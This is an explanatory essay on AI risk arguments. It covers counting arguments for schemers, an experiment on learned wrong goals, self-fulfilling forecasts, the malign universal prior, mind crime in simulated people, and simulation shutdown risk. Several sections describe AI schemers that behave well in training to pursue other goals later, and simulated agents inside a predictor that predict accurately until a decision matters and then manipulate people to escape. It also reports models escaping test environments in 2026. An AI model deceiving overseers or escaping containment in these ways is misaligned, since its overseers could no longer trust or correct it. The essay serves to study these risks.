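According to the counting argument, if training does produce an agent, it probably won't have the intended goal, because a great many goals lead to good behaviour in training and only a few match what the developers wanted. Hubinger and colleagues gave an early version of this argument. Suppose that in training a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and the reward depends on the lamp. A program whose goal is light and one whose goal is button presses behave identically, so selecting on behaviour can't separate them.

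Joe Carlsmith, a researcher on AI risk, discussed a more worrying version involving schemers, AI systems that behave well in training in order to pursue some other goal later. Almost any long-term goal could give a system a reason to scheme, whereas a non-schemer needs fairly specific motives. There seem to be far more possible schemers than non-schemers, so training seems likely to produce a schemer.

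Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, replied that the same reasoning would predict that neural networks memorise their training examples and fail on new ones. A network that sorts pictures into cats and dogs could fit its training pictures and still label 1,000 new ones in any of 2^1000 (about 10^301) ways, almost all of them no better than coin-tossing. Yet real networks label most new pictures correctly. Training is much more likely to reach some solutions than others, so counting them as if each were equally likely gives no evidence about which one it will find.

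Some people who take scheming seriously accept this criticism of the strict argument. They defend a looser one, which has the form that *counting arguments in ai safety* describes: if there are many more Xs than Ys, we should expect an X unless we have a strong reason to expect a Y. The remaining disagreement is about whether training supplies such a reason.

Another answer is that networks generalise well today because researchers spent decades finding methods that make them do so, and nobody has yet done the same for goals. This is only partly convincing, because Hubinger and colleagues cite evidence that neural networks tend to fit simple patterns even without anything added to encourage it.

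But a preference for simplicity may not favour the intended goal. In the picture example, the simple solution is usually the right one, but Hubinger and colleagues expect several wrong goals to be simpler than the right one, because there are more of them and some relate directly to what the program can sense. "Go to red things" may be easier to represent than "go to doors". This answer still uses counting, but adds a claim about what training favours that experiments can test.

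In 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in a video game where the coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end. The agent had learned a wrong goal, but hardly a random one from a vast space, because going right is simple and closely tied to what the developers wanted. Placing the coin elsewhere in a small share of the training levels made the error less common. The experiment shows that training can settle on a wrong goal, although Belrose and Pope are right that the number of possible goals proves very little.

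### Whether more compute makes such agents likelier

In the formula above, P is the amount of training. With 20 kinds of situation, the best amount of search grows with P until it reaches 10 units, which take 100 units of training to build. Any training beyond that goes into tuning. The 10-unit limit depends on the variety of situations.

The Sokoban-playing network studied by Taufeeque and colleagues has 1.29 million weights, nearly 400,000 times fewer than a model with 500 billion, but it trained on 900,000 different levels. Signs of planning appeared within the first 70 million steps of training. A learned planner therefore needs a varied task and some computation, though far less computation than a modern data centre provides.

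In practice, variety grows with compute, because a developer who can afford a larger training run usually also gives the model more text and more kinds of task. Larger models can represent more kinds of program, including optimisers, though Hubinger and colleagues point out that larger models can also represent the intended goal more accurately. In 2019 these researchers expected most models to rely on habits rather than search, because developers used far more compute to train a model than to run it. Developers have since trained language models to reason at length before answering, which leaves more room for search.

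More compute has a clearer effect once a learned optimiser exists, because it increases what the optimiser can do. Six extra steps of thinking time raised the Sokoban network's success rate by 4.7%, and a planner with a bad goal would presumably benefit in the same way. Hubinger and colleagues also describe a program that has the wrong goal but behaves well because it has found only one simple, harmless way to pursue it. Given enough time to run, it might find a harmful way that works better.

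One suggestion for making learned optimisers less likely is to limit the variety of tasks each system is trained on. A developer could build many narrow systems that together do the work of one general system. The leading AI companies have instead mostly trained single models for as many tasks as possible.

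## How a pure predictor could do harm

A system that only makes forecasts or answers questions could still do harm. A developer might build one, instead of many narrow systems, to avoid creating agents and to leave every decision to people. But a forecast can change events once people read it, and a program that predicts the world well may contain models of agents whose goals affect the program's output.

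### Forecasts that make themselves true

Suppose a bank has three large depositors and fails if any two of them withdraw their money. A trusted system announces a probability p of a run on the bank, and each depositor then withdraws with probability p, independently of the others. The true probability of a run is

3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³

The forecast is accurate if the share of depositors who withdraw equals p, the share announced, which happens at exactly three values: 0, 1/2 and 1. If the system announces 0, nobody withdraws, and if it announces 1, everybody does. Either forecast comes true, so judging forecasts only by accuracy doesn't settle whether the bank stays sound or fails. Altair's *Computation Hazards* treats this as a form of control over the user, because picking one of the accurate forecasts also picks the outcome.

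Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, developed a mathematical theory of forecasts that influence what they predict. One of their examples is a bank that judges a loan applicant likely to default, charges a high interest rate for that reason, and so makes default more likely. They write D(θ) for the distribution of outcomes when people act on a model with settings θ, and ℓ for the model's error. A model with settings θ* is "performatively stable" if

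θ* = arg min over θ of E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ*)

In words, no other settings would have a smaller average error on the outcomes that the model causes. If ℓ is squared error, the best forecast of the outcomes that p causes is 3p² − 2p³, so the stable forecasts for the bank are again 0, 1/2 and 1.

Retraining leaves a stable model unchanged. Suppose the developers replace each forecast with the frequency of bank runs that followed the previous forecast. Forecasts that start at 0.4 fall to 0.35, 0.28, 0.20 and eventually 0, while forecasts that start at 0.6 rise to 0.65, 0.72, 0.80 and eventually 1. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges if the error function is well behaved and outcomes respond weakly enough to changes in the model. Near 1/2, the true risk of a run changes by 1.5 points for every point the forecast changes, which is too strong a response for their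 guarantee to apply.

A stable forecast can be a bad one. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives examples where the only stable model has the largest error of all the available models, once each model's effect on the data is counted. Developers may still aim for stability because, as *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) explains, it is easier to certify and the main methods only require retraining. The data can't expose the problem. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) describes a stable predictor as one that nobody can prove suboptimal from the data it induces. An auditor who compared forecasts of certain runs with the runs that followed would find that every forecast had been correct.

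Developers could instead train a system to minimise its error after accounting for its own influence on the outcome, which Perdomo and colleagues call performative optimality. This can reward exaggeration. In one of their examples, the chance that a coin lands heads depends partly on the forecast. Suppose the chance is 70% when the forecast is 50%, and rises by 0.2 percentage points for each percentage point added to the forecast. A forecast of 75% is accurate, because it makes the chance 75%. But a forecast of 83% has the lowest expected squared error, even though it raises the chance to only 77%, because the outcome becomes easier to predict as heads becomes more likely.

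The same incentive can favour a forecast that causes a disaster. If the bank also has a 2% chance of failing for unrelated reasons, a reassuring forecast leaves some uncertainty, whereas a forecast of certain failure is sure to come true. A system that minimised its error and fully accounted for its own influence would predict failure.

Sometimes no forecast can be accurate, because people's response to it changes the outcome. People often act only when a forecast passes a threshold, which makes their response discontinuous, as *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) points out. Suppose a regulator rescues any bank whose announced risk of failure is 30% or more. If a rescue cuts a bank's true risk to 5%, and banks that aren't rescued have a true risk of 50%, every number the system could announce is wrong.

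Self-fulfilling forecasts require very little computing power. A newspaper can start a bank run by predicting one, and a small program can compute a credit score that makes a borrower more likely to default. The harm depends more on how many people act on the same forecast than on computing power. More computing power would matter if it let a system model its readers well enough to find forecasts that would come true because people read them. A system that produced pages of text instead of a single number might have many such forecasts to choose from.

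The first stage of a language model's training does not reward it for influencing anyone, because people have already written the text it learns to predict. But later reinforcement learning scores the model on the results of its output. Developers also train new models on web pages that earlier models partly wrote, which creates a retraining loop like the one Perdomo and colleagues studied.

### Asking for the forecast that nobody reads

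One proposed remedy is to ask for the forecast that would hold if nobody read it. Altair described a version that asks the predictor what it would have predicted if nobody had asked. This question might have a single answer, such as 10%, which depends on the bank's loans and cash reserves and not on the announcement.

Developers could avoid rewarding a system for influencing its readers by sealing a random share of its forecasts until after the event and scoring it only on those. Nobody would see the scored forecasts in time to act on them, so influencing readers would not improve the system's score. The seal would have to cover every copy of the system, since people might otherwise get the same forecast from another copy.

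Altair saw two limits to the remedy. The first is that a very accurate predictor might be unable to handle the false premise and just report that people would have asked anyway. Sealing forecasts partly addresses this, because some forecasts really go unread. The second, which sealing doesn't address, is that a forecast stops being accurate once people act on it. In the three-depositor example, announcing 10% lowers the true risk to 2.8%, but announcing 70% raises it to 78%. The remedy prevents the system from choosing among self-fulfilling forecasts, but even an honest forecast can start a run.

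### Agents inside a predictor

Altair worried that a predictor or oracle might simulate an agent more capable than itself, either because such agents exist in the world or because studying them improves its answers. The simulated agent might infer from past questions what kind of people had built the computer, and then distort the answers to persuade those people to let it out.

Such an agent could affect the world only through the predictor's output, and the predictor would rely on the simulation only while the simulation predicted well. An agent that pursued its own aims immediately would make bad predictions and lose its influence. It would do better to predict accurately until an answer really mattered to those aims. In 2016 Paul Christiano argued that this problem affects even an ideal predictor with unlimited computing power.

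### Solomonoff induction

The ideal predictor is Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. It treats every possible program as a hypothesis about the data and gives a string of bits x the probability

M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p))

The sum covers every program p whose output begins with x, except those with unnecessary bits at the end. Leaving those out keeps the total from exceeding 1. ℓ(p) is the length of p in bits, so each extra bit halves a program's weight. To predict what follows 0101, one compares M(01010) with M(01011). If only two programs fit, a 20-bit one that repeats 01 forever and a 30-bit one that switches to all 1s after the fourth digit, the odds are 1,024 to 1 that the next bit is 0.

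This weighting, known as the universal prior, is a mathematical version of the preference for simple explanations. As Arbital's *Solomonoff induction* notes, only a program's length affects its weight, not the memory it needs. Running time doesn't matter either. A program that simulates a universe for billions of years can therefore outweigh a fast program that is a few bits longer. No computer can calculate M exactly, because no general method can tell which programs will eventually produce the right output.

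### Christiano's argument

Christiano argued that reasoners inside some of these programs could take control of the predictions. His argument runs as follows:

1. Someone uses the universal prior to predict the readings of a camera and bases an important decision on the result.
2. The intended explanation is long. It has to describe the laws of physics and also pick out one sensor on one planet in a vast universe.
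3. Some short programs describe universes with simple laws and run them long enough for intelligent life to evolve and spread.
4. The inhabitants may discover that their physics is simple, and realise that short programs can read data out of their universe. What they do therefore affects the universal prior.
5. They could gain by influencing decisions in other universes, such as which program people there run next. They look for places where someone relies on the prior, and copy the camera's data into parts of their own world that a short program might read.
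6. Their accurate predictions earn them a large share of the weight. When the important decision comes, they change the prediction to suit themselves.

Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* illustrates the fourth step with a program that simulates our universe. Starting in the year 2100, the program outputs a 1 every hour if there is a cubic metre of iron on the Moon and a 0 if there isn't. People could control its predictions by moving iron, though the program is too complicated to have much weight in the prior.

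Xu guesses that the rule of the Game of Life, a starting pattern and a way to read out a cell could together specify a suitable universe in about 16 bytes, with a plausible range of 10 to 1,000. Xu estimates that the data behind an important decision contains at least a million bytes of information. The 16-byte guess assumes that intelligent life could evolve from a pattern in an eight-by-eight square, which nobody has shown.

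The inhabitants could also concentrate their efforts. Xu suggests that they might care about only one in a million to one in a billion universes, and only one in a thousand decisions within those universes. Ignoring the rest would multiply their weight in the decisions they care about by 10^9 to 10^12, as if their program were 30 to 40 bits shorter.

### What the manipulators' program would cost

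Michael Cohen's *Response to "What does the universal prior actually look like?"* objects that the inhabitants of a simulated universe can't see which part of it a program reads, because two programs can simulate the same universe and differ only in what they output. Christiano replied that the intended program also needs a complicated rule to read one particular camera, while the inhabitants would at least be trying to make their data easy to read and could write it in many likely places at once.

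Cohen later estimated the cost of each step in bits:

| Requirement | Estimated bits |
|---|---|
| Intelligent life emerges | 18 |
| The program hasn't started its output by then | 18 |
| The inhabitants guess correctly how to control the output | 40 |
| They decide to copy data from important decisions elsewhere | 15 |
| They decide to betray the user at some point | 5 |
| Total for the manipulators | 96 |
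| A program that finds such data directly, without inhabitants | 30 |

On these figures, the harmless program in the last row outweighs the manipulators by a factor of 2^66, or about 7 × 10^19. But the estimates were very uncertain, and no experiment could settle any of them. Cohen gave a range of 18 to 150 bits for guessing how to control the output, and lowered the estimate from 40 bits to 25 during the discussion. Christiano thought that a program looking for signals that inhabitants had left on purpose would be simpler than one looking for important decisions. The 15 and 5 bits together imply that only one civilisation in a million would attempt the manipulation, which he found surprisingly low but not indefensible.

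Cole Wyeth, who had rejected the argument, later decided that it wasn't obviously flawed. *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* explains that Solomonoff induction doesn't assume it is running on a computer. It therefore has to use bits to explain why its data come from a sensor on an inhabited planet rather than from inside a star. Manipulators would simulate only worlds with decision-makers, so a program that contains them doesn't need extra bits for much of this explanation.

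Even so, Wyeth guessed that the prior probably isn't malign in practice. The manipulators' universe would have to be simple, produce intelligent life fairly early and supply a lot of computing power. Its inhabitants would also have to care strongly about other universes. These requirements make the argument much weaker as a forecast than as a warning that an ideal method of prediction isn't automatically safe.

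### Limited computation

A manipulator is far beyond the reach of an exhaustive search. Extending the search from the 79 bits of the earlier example to Cohen's 96 would mean running about 130,000 times as many programs, each for enough steps for life to evolve.

*am i confused about the malign universal prior argument* uses the limits on computation to object to the argument. The manipulators live in a computable universe, so they can't calculate the universal prior or simulate anyone who does. They could simulate people who use a practical predictor, but a practical predictor would favour fast programs, and a program that simulates a whole universe is extremely slow. The manipulators could therefore influence only the ideal predictor, and they couldn't work out how to use that influence.

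One commenter replied that manipulation doesn't require a complete simulation. An expert on a panel of ten can guess how a government will weigh the panel's advice without fully simulating the government. A manipulator inside a predictor would only need to predict more efficiently than the procedure that found it. Practical procedures are seldom as efficient as possible, so the reply is a reasonable answer to the claim that such manipulation is impossible, but it doesn't show that manipulation is likely.

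Christiano also pointed out that nobody has to run the programs. He was concerned about systems that reason about the universal prior in the abstract and imagine what the inhabitants would do. This might take far less computation than simulating a universe, but it would take a very capable reasoner, and nobody has estimated how many FLOP it would need. Christiano acknowledged that the argument would fail if no civilisation acted on such an indirect connection.

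Another approach is to penalise slow programs. Schmidhuber (2002) objected that the universal prior gives high probability to some data that are extremely hard to compute, and proposed a measure based on the fastest way to compute them. In the version Xu describes, the penalty is the program's length plus the logarithm of its running time. Simulating a universe for 10^50 steps would then add 166 bits to the penalty. This would be a severe handicap if the competing program were fast and of similar length, but would matter little if it were a million bytes long.

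Strict limits on length and running time also make it possible to bound a predictor's errors. In the comments under Wyeth's post, one person noted that if some permitted program of 1,000 bits predicts the data, the predictor's total error can exceed that program's by only about 1,000 bits. Another answered that this doesn't control when the errors happen. Putting 99.9% confidence in the wrong answer adds only about 10 bits of error, so a manipulator could do it at the one moment that mattered and stay within the bound.

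### Whether real training resembles the universal prior

Training a neural network doesn't involve running through a list of programs. Some practical approximations to Solomonoff induction are simpler still. *Learning Universal Predictors* mentions Context Tree Weighting, which predicts each bit from patterns in the bits just before it, so it can't contain a simulated civilisation.

Large networks can represent far more complicated things. Christiano argued in *Better priors as a safety problem* that fitting a network implicitly uses a "wrong" prior and can make it generalise in ways people don't endorse. This worry is broader than manipulation from another universe. The video-game agent that ran past the coin in Langosco's experiment is a small example.

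In a review of Xu's post, Vanessa Kosoy argued that the malign prior threatens any sufficiently powerful AI that favours simple explanations, forms hypotheses about its own observations, and can reason about what other universes contain. Kosoy imagined a mind that wakes up in a magical kingdom, where wizards have summoned it to save them. It wonders why it is the saviour and not a milkmaid or a clump of seawater. This would make sense if someone had built a simulation around the saviour, so the mind decides to serve the simulators.

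A commenter objected that people don't let such abstract reasoning override their attachment to those in front of them, and suggested training an AI to stop and ask when its motives conflict. Kosoy replied that an AI that stopped at every small conflict would never do anything. If it tolerated some conflict, it would come to favor the simulation hypothesis, which would explain so much that the ordinary hypothesis left unexplained. The reply assumes that the AI would let a theory about other universes guide its actions, which the commenter doubted.

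There is no known case of imagined reasoners in another universe controlling a language model's predictions. Language models imitate people with goals and can plan a rhyme a few words ahead, but the malign prior argument requires much more elaborate reasoning. Even if researchers found a model that predicted well until the stakes were high, a learned optimiser with a wrong goal would be a simpler explanation than a malign prior.

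## Simulated people and simulated worlds

A predictor that contained a conscious model of a person could do harm even if nobody read its forecasts. In *Nonperson Predicates* (2008), Yudkowsky wrote that he found this problem so frightening that he usually avoided talking about it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named such harms "mind crime" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The Alignment Forum uses the term for any mistreatment of a computational process that has moral value.

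The argument that a large computation could commit mind crime on a huge scale needs four premises:

1. The right computation is enough to produce experience, whatever hardware it runs on.
2. A very accurate model of a person may be such a computation.
3. Large computing systems may build models that accurate.
4. They would create, harm and delete these models in great numbers.

### Whether a computation can have experiences

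Philosophers call the first premise substrate independence. In the best-known argument for it, David Chalmers imagined replacing a person's neurons one at a time with chips that send the same signals. The person would behave normally throughout, even when describing the taste of coffee. If chips can't support experience, then the person's experience must either vanish when one particular neuron is replaced or fade away while the person sincerely insists that nothing has changed. Both possibilities seem hard to believe, though the argument assumes that a chip can copy everything important that a neuron does.

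Greene (2018) writes in *The Termination Risks of Simulation Science* that most philosophers of mind accept substrate independence, but some well-known theories are incompatible with it. John Searle held that a simulated mind is no more a mind than a simulated rainstorm is wet. According to the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory, consciousness depends on how a system's physical parts affect one another, and an ordinary computer has almost no consciousness, whatever program it runs. In *Simulation Scenarios and Philosophy*, Godfrey-Smith (2023) doubts that computers could run humanlike brain simulations at all, partly because he questions whether a mind can depend so little on what it is made of.

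These theories are only partly reassuring. They disagree about what a computer lacks, and behaviour can't settle the question, because a faithful simulation of a brain would report experiences whether or not it had any. Integrated information theory rules out consciousness only in conventional computers, so under that theory hardware wired like a brain might still be conscious. Someone who is 90% sure that computers can't be conscious still has to allow a 10% chance that a million simulated victims are conscious.

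### How accurate the model has to be

Yudkowsky defended the second premise with an example from astronomy. Early astronomers predicted the planets' movements with combinations of circles that matched nothing in the real solar system. Later astronomers used the law of gravity to calculate each planet's position from moment to moment, accurately enough to infer Neptune's existence from irregularities in Uranus's orbit. Similarly, he argued, the most accurate model of a person may be a detailed simulation of that person's thinking. If asked whether it was conscious, the model would say yes for much the same reasons as the person would.

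Most predictions don't need anything so detailed. In *Computation Hazards*, Altair imagined someone asking a predictor what an engineer would do if offered a contract. The engineer's past decisions and the usual pay for such work would probably be enough for a good forecast. A predictor will also rarely have the data for a detailed model. Even all of a person's emails, for example, wouldn't show how their neurons connect.

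Missing data could make things worse, though, because a system that didn't know which detailed model was right might try many of them. Yudkowsky suggested that an AI might create trillions of conscious models as hypotheses, each of which would die when the evidence ruled it out. He also doubted that leaving out detail would prevent consciousness, because a part of a model that stands for something abstract is still a working part, and a system of such parts might be sentient. His argument shows that simplifying a model doesn't guarantee that it isn't conscious, but it gives no reason to think that most simplified models are.

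A program's claim to be conscious has become less useful as evidence, because language models can write a convincing one after learning from text by conscious people. The claim doesn't show that the program reached it in the way a person would.

Saving computation may also affect which models are conscious. In *Simulation Typology and Termination Risks*, Turchin, Batin and colleagues (2019) consider the possibility that consciousness takes a lot of computation and has little practical use. Simulations built to save computation would then mostly contain characters who act like people but feel nothing. They also note that consciousness might instead be a general side effect of computation. If it does take a lot of computation, scarce computing power gives some protection against creating conscious characters, because developers with plenty of computing power have less reason to leave consciousness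 out.

Arbital's *Mindcrime* lists two further ways it could happen. An AI might simulate alien civilisations that could be simulating it, like the manipulators in Christiano's argument. Or the most efficient design for some part of the AI might be a subagent that is itself a person. The engineer example doesn't address the second possibility, because the AI wouldn't be trying to predict anybody.

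### How many minds a cluster could match

*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) draws on consultations with more than 30 experts and compares several kinds of estimate. The one it relies on most starts from the brain's mechanisms. The brain has roughly 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the junctions between neurons, and each passes on a signal 0.1 to 1 times a second on average. That gives 10^13 to 10^15 signals a second. If a computer needs 1 to 100 FLOP to reproduce the effect of each signal, matching the brain takes 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

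Other methods scaled up from artificial systems that do the work of the retina or the visual cortex, or used the brain's energy consumption to set an upper limit. Carlsmith concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough for the brain's tasks, and gave less than a 10% chance that they require more than 10^21. Dividing the peak speed of a cluster by these figures gives the number of brains it could match:

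| FLOP/s per brain | Cluster of 10^20 FLOP/s (about 100,000 H100s) | Colossus 2 (about 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 10 million | 150 million |
| 10^15 | 100,000 | 1.5 million |
| 10^17 | 1,000 | 15,000 |
| 10^21 | 0.1 | 1.5 |

Running each of Yudkowsky's trillion discarded hypotheses for one second of thought at 10^15 FLOP/s would take 10^27 FLOP in total, about twice the estimate for training Grok 4. The smaller cluster would need about four months at peak speed, and Colossus 2 about eight days.

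But simulations are limited by memory as well as by operations per second. Carlsmith notes that the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich, who ran a large brain simulation, didn't have the 10,000 terabytes of memory needed to store the strength of every synapse, so his program regenerated the simulated anatomy at every time step. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, so 100,000 of them have 8,000 terabytes, which is too little for even one such brain. A more efficient model might need much less memory, but the table's figures could still be far too high for detailed simulations.

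The table also doesn't measure consciousness. Carlsmith estimated how much computation it would take to perform the brain's tasks with the right software, which people may not know how to write, and he warned against reading the result as the FLOP/s "equivalent" of a brain. A weather model running at 10^15 FLOP/s contains no conscious beings. A program might also do everything a person can do by methods quite unlike a brain's, and under some theories it would then have no experience. The table could also overstate the computation needed for suffering, since an animal much simpler than a human can presumably suffer, and simulating one might take far less.

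### Whether running a program creates anyone

Some people deny that running a simulation brings anyone into existence. In a comment under *Computation Hazards*, the LessWrong user Viliam_Bur compared it to looking through a window. On this view, the simulated people already exist somewhere in a vast collection of possible universes, and declining to simulate their suffering helps them no more than closing our eyes would. Another commenter, Pentashagon, argued mathematically that a program and its input already determine everything that happens in the simulation, including every thought and pain, so running it only lets us find out what happens.

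This reasoning would also excuse leaving the sick untreated. If suffering is real whenever some program describes it, then every possible illness is already hurting someone, and curing a patient doesn't reduce total suffering. Most people think physical events matter more than mere possibilities. A simulation runs on physical chips, so anyone who holds this view and accepts substrate independence has reason to care about the people inside.

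It is harder to answer Viliam_Bur's questions about whether running the same simulation a thousand times causes a thousand times the suffering, and whether copying the saved data to a thousand disks adds any. Turchin and colleagues consider a related case in which someone splits a computer lengthwise into two thinner computers that run the same mind on half the energy each. To avoid doubling the number of minds by slicing, they suggest that a mind's weight, meaning how likely an observer is to be that mind, depends on the energy its computation uses. If moral importance followed the same rule, a billion simulated people, each a million times more energy-efficient than a brain, would count for as much as a thousand ordinary people. But it would be odd if making someone's brain more efficient made their pain matter less.

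People also disagree about whether deletion is a harm. Altair thought that ending the simulation would probably kill the people in it. One commenter thought it good for a happy person to exist even briefly, and wanted to prevent only the creation of unhappy people. But a system that tests hypotheses about people in wars, hospitals and prisons would create many unhappy people. Another commenter suggested blocking the pain, as drugs can in real patients. However, a simulated patient who feels no pain would behave differently, which might make the prediction less accurate.

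### Testing whether a program is a person

Yudkowsky proposed screening models before running them, using what he called a nonperson predicate. This is a test N that returns 0 or 1 for any program x and meets one condition:

If x is a person, N(x) = 1

A result of 0 means that the program is definitely not a person. A result of 1 means only that it might be, because the test may return either answer for a program that isn't a person. Developers could combine several trusted tests and run any program for which at least one returned 0.

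The test can return 1 whenever there is doubt, so some cases are easy. Altair's example is a program that squares the numbers from 1 to 100. A test could also pass any program that uses less than a kilobyte of memory, and nobody would need a theory of consciousness to trust that rule. A test that returned 1 for everything would also meet the condition, but it would stop the AI from doing anything.

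The programs that are difficult to judge are the useful ones. LessWrong user butnaru quotes the point that the test must also allow some very complex programs, such as adequate models of people or of future versions of the AI. Allowing these safely requires knowing which features make a model a person. Altair mentioned rejecting any program that contains a structure matching the human genome. This might catch a simulated embryo but would miss a simulated brain without DNA.

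One of Altair's commenters objected that Rice's theorem rules out any general test for suffering. Under the theorem, no procedure can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. This rules out a test that always gives the right answer, but still allows one that sometimes answers "maybe". The theorem also doesn't cover programs that must stop within a fixed number of steps, as every real computation does. In principle, anyone can find out what such a program does by running it, but running it could cause the harm that the test is meant to prevent.

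*Computation Hazards* notes that a test could also create a person by accident, either by running part of the program to see what it does or by modeling a person for comparison. Asking a powerful AI to work out the answer doesn't avoid the problem. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post pointed out that the AI would have to understand consciousness without simulating anything conscious.

Small error rates would matter at this scale. If an AI considered a billion models that are people, and the test wrongly cleared one in a million as nonpersons, the AI would still run a thousand of them. In 2008 Yudkowsky said he had no nontrivial nonperson predicate, and nobody seems to have since produced one that could clear a detailed model of a human being.

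### Simulations that people build on purpose

People might also build simulated societies deliberately. Saad (2023), in *Simulations and Catastrophic Risks*, considers simulations of at least tens of thousands of interacting minds, which may or may not be conscious. He thinks that unless a catastrophe or strict regulation halts technological progress, there is more than a 90% chance that people will run thousands of such simulations within a century, for research, entertainment or profit. When he wrote, researchers had already built a simulated community of 25 characters controlled by ChatGPT.

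Saad is less confident that the inhabitants will be conscious. If technological progress continues, he gives about a 60% chance that large simulations with conscious minds will become feasible. If they do, he gives these chances for whether people will run them on a large scale, meaning at least thousands of such simulations:

- about 40% that people do so unwittingly
- about 60% that they do so intentionally
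- about 25% that they don't do so at all

The first two overlap, since people might do both. Multiplying 0.6 by 0.4 gives a 24% chance that people will run thousands of simulations containing conscious minds without believing that the simulations contain them. The estimate is one philosopher's judgement, and a reader who rejects substrate independence would put it much lower.

Some of the uses Saad describes are meant to prevent disasters. Researchers might simulate many versions of the 21st century to see how often nuclear war breaks out, or look ahead for an invention that would destroy the civilisation that made it. A more realistic simulation would give more reliable results, but its inhabitants would also be more likely to be conscious, in which case each simulated war might kill real victims.

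AI developers could face the same conflict. Testing a dangerous system in a virtual world protects people outside, but the system and the characters around it might be able to suffer. In one of Saad's scenarios, set in 2042, governments require extensive testing of this kind, and the AI agents in testing facilities outnumber humans. He also warns that people could use simulations to manipulate or threaten others. A threat to torture simulated people could work if the target merely believed that those people could suffer.

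### Whether a simulation could end our own world

In 2003 Bostrom argued that our world might be a simulation. Harris explains in *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered* that Bostrom concluded at least one of three things is true: humanity will very probably die out before reaching a far more advanced stage, civilisations that reach it almost never simulate their own history, or we almost certainly live in a simulation. Bostrom saw no strong reason to favour one of these over the others. Chalmers puts the chance that we live in a simulation at roughly 25%, while Godfrey-Smith doesn't take the possibility seriously.

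Greene argues that if we live in a simulation, building our own could be fatal. The computer in the unsimulated world has to do the work of every simulation nested inside it. If each simulated civilisation ran billions of simulations of its own, the demand would grow without limit. Programmers today usually stop a program that uses up its resources, and the simulators might do the same to our world. They could instead change our physics or psychology so that we never built simulations, but then they could no longer learn from our world what their own history might have been like.

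Greene illustrates the decision with a computer scientist called Margaret, who has written a program that would simulate her past life millions of times. To prevent endless nesting, it deletes any simulated Margaret who decides to run the program. Say that running it is worth 1 if she is unsimulated and −1 if she is simulated, and that not running it is worth 0. If p is the probability that she is unsimulated, given that she decides to run it, the expected value of running it is

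p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1

If there are a million simulated Margarets who reason exactly as she does, p is about one in a million and the expected value is almost −1, so she shouldn't run it. If death is a thousand times worse than the results are good, she should run it only if she is more than 99.9% sure that she isn't simulated.

This calculation treats Margaret's choice as evidence about whether she is simulated. Causal decision theory, which counts only what a choice brings about, may give no stable answer. The more confident she is that she will run the program, the more confident she should be that running it would kill her, but leaning towards not running it should make her think it safer to run. Greene concludes that if Margaret expects to refuse for reasons that her unsimulated self would share, she can infer that she probably isn't simulated.

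Nobody knows whether our world has Margaret's deletion rule, but Greene argues that scientists shouldn't run an experiment unless the chance that it will destroy us is exceedingly small. He thinks that if the Large Hadron Collider had carried even a 0.001% risk of an implosion, only extreme benefits would have justified the research.

One objection is that population growth and ordinary computing also use the simulators' resources. Greene replies that even a giant computer proving theorems needs a limited amount of computation that simulators could in principle predict, whereas nested simulations could multiply indefinitely. Today's AI would add very little to the simulators' load on any such account. If simulating a brain takes 10^15 FLOP/s, simulating eight billion people takes 8 × 10^24 FLOP/s, about 400 times the peak speed of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold through 2025.

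Greene also opposes experiments to find out whether we live in a simulation, which he compares to checking whether a gun is loaded by playing Russian roulette. The physicists Silas Beane, Zohreh Davoudi and Martin Savage proposed looking for traces of a grid in the behaviour of high-energy cosmic rays. Finding none would prove little, because a better simulation might leave no traces. But if we found a grid, our history might become useless to the simulators, who could then end the simulation.

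Turchin and colleagues describe another test, which used computer memory errors caused by cosmic rays. If radiation in the simulators' world caused the errors, moving a computer within our world wouldn't change the error rate. The rate fell sharply in an underground bunker, so the cause is in our world. The test did no visible harm, but its result was the uninformative kind that Greene considers safe.

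Philosophers who replied to Greene denied that discovering we are simulated would put us in danger. People who learned that their world was simulated would still have jobs, wars and climate change to deal with, and many already believe that someone created the world. A mistaken experiment could also convince people in an unsimulated world that they were simulated, so the simulators might learn something about their own world by watching how we reacted. The simulators might even be simulated themselves and hope that we would make the discovery. In that case, caution would be as good a reason to do the experiment as to avoid it.

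These replies work well against Greene's case for avoiding experiments, but not against his worry about nested simulations, which depends on how much computation the simulations need as well as on the simulators' curiosity. Greene says his argument differs from Pascal's Wager because it uses finite values and a specific hypothesis instead of infinite rewards. It does, but its conclusion still depends on probabilities that nobody can estimate.

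Doing nothing might not keep us safe either. Turchin and colleagues expect most of the likely kinds of simulation to end within a few hundred years, because their owners will have learned what they wanted. Saad calls shutdown a neglected risk but says it is unclear how much anyone could reduce it. All these forecasts rely on what people know about computers and programmers, and if our world is simulated, the computer running it might have quite different limits.

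## Accidents during large AI training runs

Developers train and test AI systems in closed virtual environments, which are supposed to protect everyone outside. In 2026, several of these environments failed to contain unreleased models. The models were capable enough to cause trouble partly because developers had used so much compute to train them.

### What scaling laws predict

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to the results of many training runs, that relates a model's prediction error to its size and the amount of training data. Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published influential ones in 2020. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, followed in 2022 with this version:

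L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

N is the number of weights and D is the number of word fragments in the training text. L is the model's average error. For each fragment, the error is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the fragment that came next, so a perfect predictor would score 0. The 1.69 stays however large the model gets, because nobody can fully predict what a person will write. The other two terms shrink as the model and its training text grow.

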